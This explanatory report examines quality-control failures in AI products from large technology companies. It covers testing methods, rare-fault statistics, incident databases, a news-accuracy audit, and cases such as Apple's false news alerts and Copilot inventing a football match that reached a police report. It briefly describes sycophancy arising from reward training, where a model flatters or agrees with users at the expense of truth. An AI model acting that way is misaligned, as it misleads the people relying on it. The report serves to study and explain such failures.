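# Quality-control failures in AI products at large technology companies and their consequences for users

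## How AI features are built, tested and released

Large technology companies have added artificial intelligence (AI) to everyday products such as search engines, phones and office software, and have launched new AI products, especially chatbots. An AI feature is a function of a released product whose output comes from an AI model, such as the summary at the top of a page of search results or a chatbot's reply. Some of these features have given false answers, invented facts, produced dangerous or abusive content, or got worse after an update. Quality control means catching such faults before they reach users, and catching the rest soon afterwards. A quality-control failure is a fault in a released AI feature that violates the company's own standards and that its checks missed or let through.

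Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the ordinary search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had more than one billion users and that Google had combined the two into one search experience. At that scale, a fault in one answer out of a hundred thousand still reaches many people, which is much of why quality control is hard.

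### From the model to the screen

Suppose a user types "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" into a search engine with a summary feature. Badly stored rice can cause food poisoning, so a wrong answer could make the user ill. Six layers produce the text the user reads, and any of them can introduce a fault.

The lowest layer of an AI feature is a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model can write a fluent sentence whether or not anything in that text supports it. It may produce a storage time with no basis in any source, which is a fabrication (commonly called a hallucination), or it may repeat a mistake that thousands of web pages share.

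The company then trains the model further on reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. There are signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the company decides how much each one counts. A bad weighting alone can cause a fault. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to short, confident answers, a signal built from those ratings pushes the model towards such answers, whether or not they are right. The same pressure can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Companies can also reward accuracy. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes rewarding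 AI Mode's model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its sources support.

Engineers can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message, much faster than they can retrain the model. An instruction to answer in two sentences could make the model leave the warning about cooling the rice quickly out of the rice answer. Something similar happened in April 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic added an instruction to make the models less wordy, and in combination with other prompt changes, this made their code worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

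A search summary also draws on web pages. Google's ranking systems fetch pages from its search index, and the model writes from their text and links to them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. If the page on rice is a joke, or ten years old, the summary will have the same fault. FastSearch, a service that supplies pages to Google's Gemini models, is quicker than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality, according to a ruling in the Google monopoly case quoted by Search Engine Land.

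An AI summary can be wrong even when its sources are good. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected summaries over 40 days in spring 2026 and found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the credibility of the cited sites and how faithfully the summary reflected them. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its cited sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. A company should therefore not expect better retrieval to eliminate the model's errors in summarizing.

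Guardrails come next. These are filters, rules or training measures meant to stop prohibited output. Google's include SafeSearch, which screens out explicit material, and rules about when a summary should appear. A guardrail can fail by misclassifying its input, for example by treating the rice question as cookery when it is also about health. Outsiders cannot easily judge the rules because Google does not publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 7.5% of trending queries about politics and 26.6% of those about health, though the health sample held only 278 queries.

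The AI summary sits above the other search results, and the page cuts long summaries short until the user clicks "Show more", so a correct caveat can end up where few people look. Many users may not realise that a machine wrote the text, because they opened a search engine rather than a chatbot.

### The checks, in order

Google and OpenAI describe broadly similar checks. They start with offline evaluation, which tests a feature on a fixed set of prompts before users see it. These tests are easy to repeat and good at detecting a drop in anything somebody thought to measure, such as arithmetic or factual recall, but they miss faults that nobody wrote a test for.

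Hands-on expert testing can catch some of the problems that scores miss. Staff who know how the product should behave spend hours using it, and they can notice an odd tone or a recurring behavior. But these testers are few and they report impressions, so when an impression conflicts with good scores, somebody has to decide which to believe.

Safety tests check for known harms, and in red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get around the guardrails. These checks are the most likely to be launch-blocking, meaning the company must resolve a bad result before release. They work best against malicious users and are less suited to catching false answers to ordinary questions, such as one about rice. OpenAI has tests for hallucinations, but as of May 2025 it used them more to track progress than to block launches.

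In an A/B test, the company gives some users the new version and the rest the old one, then compares the two groups. It typically measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because these measures depend on what users notice and react to, the test is poor at detecting errors that users cannot see. Someone who believes a false storage time, for example, has no reason to press thumbs-down and may well come back with another question, which counts in the new version's favour.

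A staged rollout releases the feature to a growing share of users, with checks at each step. It exposes the feature to far more questions than any test set and limits how many people a bad version reaches. This works only if each stage lasts long enough for problems to appear. Before rolling out AI Overviews, Google offered it to volunteers through Search Labs, its programme for experiments. Such volunteers are probably more forgiving, and more alert to mistakes, than the general public.

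After release, companies monitor feedback, complaints and usage, and if necessary roll back the release by returning the product to an earlier version or switching the feature off. Monitoring can catch problems that every earlier check missed, but only after they have reached users, and the evidence is often unclear. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first could not tell them from the normal variation in feedback. Several changes had each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and neither the company's own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Privacy controls can also make bugs harder to find. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company on an earlier episode in which such controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find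 the bugs.

### Why ordinary software tests carry over poorly

Unlike a conventional program, an AI feature can return different outputs for the same input, and a tester cannot write down in advance what the output should be. The feature also accepts any input.

People can phrase the rice question in thousands of ways, and small differences in wording can change the answer. Google's list of AI Mode's limitations gives the example of "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", which may get different answers. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) adds that a response depends not only on the question but also on the earlier conversation, the state of the system and outside knowledge. A summary that passed a test can therefore fail it a day later because somebody edited a web page.

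Even when everything else stays the same, a model's output can vary, because models normally choose each next word with some randomness. Engineers can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), slight differences remain because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches. This variation makes it harder to spot a regression, which is a loss of quality caused by an update. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that exact comparison of old and new outputs becomes unreliable, because a changed sentence may or may not be a fault.

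Somebody must also decide what counts as correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers is acceptable. Official advice on storing rice, for example, differs between countries, so a cautious answer and a practical one might both be fine. Sources can disagree even on plain facts. Xu and colleagues found that one cited source dated the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024. Terragni (2026) writes in *From Untestable to Testable* that human labellers may not agree on what "correct" looks like. They agree much more when the question is narrow. Two annotators judged whether cited pages supported 100 claims from the AI Overviews study, and their agreement scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they were not judging whether the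 claims were true.

Terragni recommends metamorphic testing as a partial solution. The tester needs to know only how the answer should change when the question does, not what the right answer is. If a paraphrase of the rice question produces a different storage time, something is wrong, even if the tester does not know which figure is right. His group used 36 such rules to run about 560,000 tests on three language models (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2), and the models broke the rules in 18% of cases on average. The researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the others, for example, the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. The method also cannot catch an answer that is wrong in the same way every time. Unlike a failed test in ordinary software, a genuine violation does not lead the engineer to a faulty line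 of code, because the cause may lie in the prompt, the filters or the model's billions of parameters.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose the company solves all of this, runs 10,000 test prompts and finds no faulty answer. The true fault rate could still be above zero. If each answer has a probability p of being faulty, the chance of seeing no fault in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, which is p ≈ 3/n, or about 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

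For 10,000 prompts, the limit is 3 in 10,000. A feature that gives a billion answers a day could pass the test with no failures and still produce up to 300,000 faulty answers a day. A billion is realistic because Google handles over five trillion searches a year, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), or nearly 14 billion a day. Only a fraction of those would need to trigger a summary to reach a billion. Xu and colleagues got a summary on 13.7% of their queries, but these were trending queries, which are not typical of all searches.

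A larger test lowers the upper limit on the estimated failure rate, but slowly. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million prompts without a failure. If a person spends a minute checking each answer, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An AI grader removes this labour but misses some faulty answers. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles.

All this depends on test prompts resembling real use, and they often do not. Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) listed the company's tests before launch, which included red teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a share of live traffic. The question that embarrassed Google, "How many rocks should I eat?", was one that practically nobody had asked before, so a sample of typical queries would not have contained it, however large. Real use also changes with the news. In the spring 2026 study, the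 busiest days coincided with events such as the Oscars and the Artemis II launch, when people ask things that no prompt set from the month before could include.

Another approach is to forecast rare faults before they appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a model would show an unwanted behaviour if it were given the same query many times. This share is the query's elicitation probability. A query that looks safe after one try may have a probability of, say, one in a thousand. Over n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which climbs towards certainty as n grows, even when every p is small.

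The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability rises predictably with the number of queries. Plotted as −log(−log p) against log n, it follows a roughly straight line, so they could fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test set and extend it. They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, which makes it a coarse but useful warning. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and a product that gives a billion answers a day handles about 10,000 times as many queries as the largest simulated deployment.

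### What counts as a failure

No test can bring the error rate to zero, so it makes little sense to call every wrong answer a quality-control failure. Under the definition used in this report, a fault counts as one if the company's own standards ruled it out. Companies usually publish these standards in content policies, product descriptions and statements about how a model should behave. A notice that the AI can make mistakes does not change the standards, because warning that faults will occur is different from saying they are acceptable.

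Five types of failure need separating, because different checks catch them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The output states something false | An overview puts Artemis II in lunar orbit |
| Fabrication | The output states as fact something with no basis in the source or the world | A summary cites a rice-storage study that does not exist (imagined) |
| Dangerous or abusive output | The output could injure the user, or insults or threatens someone | A summary advises leaving cooked rice out overnight (imagined) |
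| Foreseeable misuse | A user asks for something harmful in a way the company could have expected, and the guardrails let it through | An image tool makes a fake nude of a real person on request (imagined) |
| Regression | An update makes a working product worse | Claude Code writes poorer code after the instruction to be brief |

The types overlap, since a fabrication about medicine can also be dangerous. Fabrication is easy to over-count. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that said tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. The claim lacked support, but it may still have been true. In misuse cases, the user got what he asked for, and the injured person is often someone who never used the product. The argument is usually over whether the misuse was foreseeable. A company can fairly say that it did not expect a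 new trick, but it cannot fairly say this about a request that people have been making of similar tools for years.

The rocks question is a harder case. Very little on the web addresses it seriously, a situation search engineers call a data void. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its site, and Google said the overview "faithfully linked" to that article. The answer was grounded, meaning its cited source supported it, but it was false. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which researchers put out information about a made-up disease and chatbots then presented it as real.

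The rocks answer is a quality-control failure, although the factual error came from the retrieved web page. One could blame the page, since search engines have always shown people what is out there, but a summary states an answer instead of leaving readers to judge a list of links. Google also holds that accuracy is paramount in Search, and it was able to check for this kind of fault, since within weeks it had limited satire in the summaries and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. The answer would still pass any audit that checks only whether the cited sources support the claims.

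### Kinds of evidence

What outsiders know about these failures comes from seven kinds of evidence:

- Reported cases, such as screenshots, complaints and news stories, can prove that a fault occurred but not how common it is. Some are forgeries: Google complained in 2024 of a very large number of faked screenshots.
- Audits are systematic tests of a live product by outsiders, with a stated sample and scoring rule. The resulting rate belongs to that sample. Sport made up just over half of the queries in the spring 2026 study of AI Overviews.
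- In experiments with users, researchers show people faulty answers and measure the effect. The participants have less at stake than someone with a real question.
- Court and regulatory records can draw on documents and testimony that nobody would volunteer. They cover only the disputes that somebody pursued, and a complaint is an allegation until a court or regulator rules on it.
- A company's post-mortem, its written account of what caused an incident and what it will change, contains technical detail that outsiders could not get. The company chooses which incidents to explain and what to leave out.
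- Internal documents and staff accounts may show what managers knew before a launch, but they reach the public in fragments, often through people in conflict with the company.
- Retests after a fix repeat the prompts that went wrong. A clean result may mean only that the company patched those prompts, or that the answer happened to come out differently that day.

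## Reported cases: features withdrawn or corrected after outsiders found faults

In six cases from December 2024 to July 2026, people outside a company found faults in one of its AI features. In five of these cases, the company then switched off all or part of the feature. The consequences ranged from a wrong date in a television recap to false claims in a police report.

### Apple's notification summaries

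In late 2024, Apple added a feature to iPhones that condensed a stack of notifications into a single alert on the lock screen. In December, its summary of BBC News notifications included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The claim appeared beside the BBC's logo, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had written it.

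Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* describes two other false alerts that carried the BBC's name. One announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final, and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, recounted a fourth false alert, noticed by the journalist Ken Schwencke, in which the feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

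The feature ran in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, but it is not known how many phones showed the false alerts. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, each summary depended on the notifications that had accumulated on that phone, and two people who received the same BBC story could see different summaries. The BBC could not check or correct the summaries.

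Apple at first declined to comment. In January it acknowledged the problem and promised an update that would make clear when a summary was machine-written. It would not suspend the feature, despite calls to do so from Reporters Without Borders and Britain's National Union of Journalists. About a week later, and more than a month after the BBC's complaint, Apple said its next software update would turn off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It later brought them back.

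A label warning that the summary may be wrong was a weak remedy, because readers can only check by opening the original notifications, which the feature is meant to spare them. Willison concluded that nobody should leave headlines to a language model without human review. That is sound advice for a newsroom, but no editor can review summaries generated on people's private phones, so Apple's real choice was whether to summarise news at all.

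### Amazon's recap of *Fallout*

In November 2025, Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, began testing AI-generated video recaps in the United States to help viewers catch up before a new season. The recap of the first season of *Fallout*, a series about the aftermath of a nuclear war, wrongly dated flashbacks set in 2077 to the 1950s. The show's pre-war world imitates the look of 1950s America, which probably caused the error. Thurrott described a second error, in which the recap had a bounty hunter give the heroine a choice to "die or join him" in the final episode.

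Viewers on Reddit and Twitter pointed out mistakes in Prime Video's AI recap of *Fallout* shortly before the show's second season was due to start on 17 December. Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025) reported that Amazon had removed the video by 15 December. The recaps of other shows had apparently been removed too, according to Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout*. The recap tool had been available for six weeks at most.

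The harm was trivial, but this is the hardest of the six failures to excuse. Amazon showed every viewer the same short recap of its own series, and an employee who knew the show could have caught both errors by watching it once. Google cannot read all its search summaries before users do, because people keep asking new questions.

### Google's health summaries

When Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024, users shared absurd answers, including one about eating rocks and another that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. Those answers were obviously wrong, but the errors that the Guardian reported in January 2026 were much harder to spot, and health charities and other experts had to explain them to the newspaper.

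One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who cannot keep their weight up may be too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex. Someone with serious liver disease could conclude from it that their results were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment. The experts were describing a risk rather than a known injury, and it is unclear how long the answers had been appearing or how many people had read them.

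Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The objection about screenshots is fair in principle, since they can cut off a caveat that changes an answer's meaning. The links are a weaker defense, because a summary can misreport a good source. Advice to see a doctor also does little to help a patient who has no reason to doubt what they just read about diet. Google soon stopped showing overviews for some of the liver queries.

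### The football match that Copilot invented

In autumn 2025, somebody at West Midlands Police in England used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, without authorisation to research the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, which was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. Copilot's output included a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. The force put this match in a written report for the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on crowd safety.

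The advisory group received the report on 24 October. More than five weeks later Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match against Maccabi. Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job* quotes his evidence. He would have expected the force to ask the London police how Maccabi's supporters had behaved there, which would have exposed the mistake. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that somebody had googled the fixture. Six days later he wrote to tell them that the fixture had come from Copilot.

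The invented match could not have led to the stadium ban on Maccabi's supporters, because the advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it saw the report. Other AI output did reach the group earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes a police letter of 10 October about violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. Some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search, though the committee did not specify which ones.

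*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that the force's spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, thought the inaccuracies would still have been in the commanders' minds. The group had the faulty report in front of it when it reconsidered the ban on 24 October, and the ban remained in place.

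It is therefore impossible to know whether the ban would have happened without Copilot. Cooke found seven other inaccuracies in the report. For example, it accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case, and such bias can lead people to accept a false search result whether or not AI wrote it.

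Maccabi's supporters could not attend the match, and many members of Birmingham's Jewish community told the committee they felt badly let down. If Copilot's output contributed to the ban, it harmed people who had no part in the search and could not have seen any warning on Copilot's screen.

Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not replicate the error, and that Copilot links to its sources, tells users they are dealing with AI and encourages them to check. The failure to replicate proves little, since the same question can produce different answers on different days. The links are a better defence, because the police could have checked the match but did not. But Copilot still stated as fact something that never happened, and some people who use it to save time will not check its answers.

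The force suspended the tool and Guildford retired. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. An investigation notice does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

### Google Earth's image tool

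On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see there. Google suggested uses such as picturing Pompeii before the eruption.

Researchers and journalists immediately tested what else Google's AI satellite image feature would produce. Henk van Ess, who investigates images from public sources, asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bombed hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he said in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's own reporters made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. An analyst writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) placed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

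Investigators rely on satellite pictures to check reports of attacks, partly because they have been hard to fake. The investigators feared that fakes would mislead the public and make it easier for governments to dismiss genuine pictures as fake.

Google defended the tool on three grounds: it blocked harmful topics, every image carried an invisible watermark called SynthID that Google's other products could detect, and the images did not appear to other users of Google Earth. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* quotes the last point. Other users would therefore not have found a fake missile site in Google Earth, and the danger came from screenshots shared elsewhere. The Federation's analyst argued that a casual viewer will not run a picture through a detector, and added that researchers had quickly disproved Google's assurance about the watermark.

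The claim about harmful topics proved false on the first day. A handful of prompts cannot establish how often the filter failed, but these were obvious requests that a tester could have tried in minutes. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July while it worked on stronger guardrails, because people were sharing images that appeared to violate its policies. By that account, this was a quality-control failure of the foreseeable-misuse type.

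It is less clear how much harm the new tool did in one day. The best-known images came from people demonstrating the problem. Fake satellite pictures were already circulating. During the war with Iran, Iranian media carried one of a damaged American base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google's AI. The new tool made such pictures easier and quicker to produce.

### Instagram's image tool

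Three weeks earlier, on 7 July 2026, Meta had released an image model called Muse Image, with a feature that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a generated picture by tagging the account. Meta did not notify the people pictured, and account holders who objected had to opt out (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026).

Critics objected to the design itself rather than to particular faulty images. The campaign group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy, the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. Everyone with a public adult account who had not opted out was exposed, including people who never used Meta's AI.

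Meta answered that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but these did not address consent. PPC Land reported that on 10 July Meta added a note to its launch announcement saying the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. Meta removed only the tagging. Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* quotes a commentator who saw "a little bit of a misconception" about what Meta had pulled.

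This case does not fit the definition of a quality-control failure well. The feature worked as Meta had designed and announced it, so no check had missed a fault. Meta reversed a product decision when people objected.

### Who noticed, and how fast the companies reacted

Most of the people who found the false answers already knew the right ones. The BBC knew its own headlines, fans knew the plot, and cancer charities knew what patients should eat. Typical users of a summary don't know the right answer, which is one reason they report so few errors through ordinary feedback buttons. Anyone willing to type an unpleasant request or read the default settings could find the faults in the two image tools.

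Google withdrew its Earth tool in a day and Meta ended tagging in three, while Apple took over a month to change its feature after the BBC complained. The difference is partly technical, because Apple shipped its change in a software update, whereas a company can switch off a web service centrally. But Apple also spent part of that month arguing that a label was enough.

These cases don't show that outsiders usually find the faults, because faults that a company catches before release rarely make the news. A collection of publicly reported failures will therefore always make the company's own checks look ineffective.

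### How incident collections work

Several projects collect such cases. One is the AI Incident Database, which is compiled largely by people. Booth (2026) describes it in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Contributors submit articles, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. The Copilot case is Incident 1400 and is based on two reports, including The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

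The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and mostly automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and labels each event an incident if harm has occurred or a hazard if harm is plausible. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Recent hazards included some in which no product had gone wrong, such as Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction and a talk by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes.

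The automatic labels can also overstate what happened. In OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, the software classed the harm to patients as "realized and ongoing", although the experts had warned of possible harm. OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* treats the circulation of the images as harm in itself. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) attributes the ban to a report containing Copilot's errors, but does not mention that the advisory group had decided on the ban before the written report existed.

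Human editors also have trouble describing the police case clearly. The AI Incident Database's title for it refers to "Erroneous Copilot-Generated Intelligence" in the ban decision. That wording is defensible given the letter of 10 October, but a reader who knows only about the invented match would think the match led to the ban.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. It is tempting to conclude that AI products are getting worse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why that does not follow. A count of incidents mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

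recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but the count alone doesn't show whether harms per use rose or fell. If the same share of harms was recorded in both years, harms per use fell by about 22% if use of AI doubled, and rose by 55% if use stayed flat. According to the OECD's own page, incidents have declined as a share of all AI news.

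The share of incidents that gets recorded also changes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, an editor's report on the AI Incident Database, lists 108 entries added from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July 2026. He warns against using such batches to measure how often incidents happen, because some entries come from old reporting that the editors had only just worked through. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton became curious about local election coverage and searched backwards from there. Totals for past years change as well, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

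Most entries are also about something other than faulty products, so they are of little use for studying quality control at Google or Apple. Scams and political influence operations were the two largest groups in that batch of 148, with 52 entries between them. In many of these, criminals or campaigners used a tool that did what they asked.

The selection starts with the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that only a small fraction of the stories, almost all in English, reach the AI Incident Database. One prolific contributor, who often supplies most of the articles on an incident, reported searching until nothing new turned up or time ran out. The number of articles per incident is therefore a poor measure of public attention.

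The databases are unlikely to include damage that builds up gradually because, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains, they define an incident as a single event. People may also conceal their use of AI at work. The Copilot search came to light only because a parliamentary committee and an inspectorate kept asking about one fixture, and an equally false statement in a report that nobody disputed would have gone unnoticed.

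A single database entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Most of the 12 described individual cases or safety tests, but one drew on a statement by OpenAI about its user numbers, and the estimated total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Entries therefore rose sixfold, while estimated harms rose several thousandfold, with much of that increase due to OpenAI's statement.

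The method starts with a precise question, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and compares how fast each has grown. It gives no answer if experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100. For Apple, the question might be how many of the iPhones that summarised news alerts displayed a false headline each month. Outsiders know neither the number of phones nor the number of false headlines, so the four published examples set a minimum for the harm but cannot be used to calculate the rate.

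### Studies that code incidents by cause

The databases are more useful for showing what kinds of things go wrong, and researchers have begun to code the entries by type. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the largest recent effort, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. They removed duplicates and OECD entries that involved no actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. They then used a language model to sort the incidents into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's, scoring 0.92 out of 1. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so these collections depend almost entirely on outsiders.

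The researchers also used filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to check whether companies had warned investors of each type of risk. They could check this for 1,901 incidents. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, a group that covers errors, malfunctions and attacks, so they can seldom claim that they had never thought of such failures. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. However, almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, which is poor evidence that anybody foresaw a particular fault.

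The same type of risk can have different causes, though. The Netanyahu alert, the liver ranges and the invented football match all count as "false information", but an engineer would look for the fault in a different place each time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) comes closer to identifying causes by assigning a main failure mode to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement between its coders on this was only 0.67, too low for firm conclusions by the usual standard. Failure modes are hard to assign from news reports, which describe the harm in detail but seldom reveal what happened inside the product.

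*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports 695 failures in the interaction between people and AI agents, drawn from an initial 3,754 records. The researchers rejected more than a quarter of the 950 records they screened by hand, in some cases because the agent had caused no actual failure. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) is a study of how many workplace incidents arise because the AI's role in a task differs from what workers and developers think it should be.

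Coding the Copilot case under several failure modes suits it better than coding it under one. A coder limited to one cause would have to choose among the model inventing a match, an employee using the model without permission, a report partly bypassing the force's intelligence unit, and an advisory group not questioning what it received.

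## Audits of how often AI products are wrong

Unlike a collection of press reports, an audit can produce a failure rate, because the auditors set the questions in advance and score every answer. The headline rates of faulty answers in recent audits range from 9% to 52%. Much of that variation comes from how the auditors chose the questions and scored the answers.

### News questions put to four chatbots

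The main audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot (Microsoft), Gemini (Google) and Perplexity (an AI search engine). The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

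The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, starting a new conversation for each. Journalists then scored 2,709 of them without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They also scored 353 answers to local questions, which the main figures don't include. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

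Some 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The chatbots differed much more on sourcing than on facts:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, leaving out misquotation | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
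| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini made the fewest factual errors but had by far the worst overall score because of its sourcing. In 42% of its answers it did not link to a specific page, and in 54% it credited a source wrongly or in a way that nobody could check, with phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources".

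The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini's answers named the requested source without using it. One answer attributed its information to NPR, but none of the 11 sources it listed was from NPR. Few people type such a request, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer false attributions. The missing links are harder to explain by the request, since asking for sources should produce more links. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

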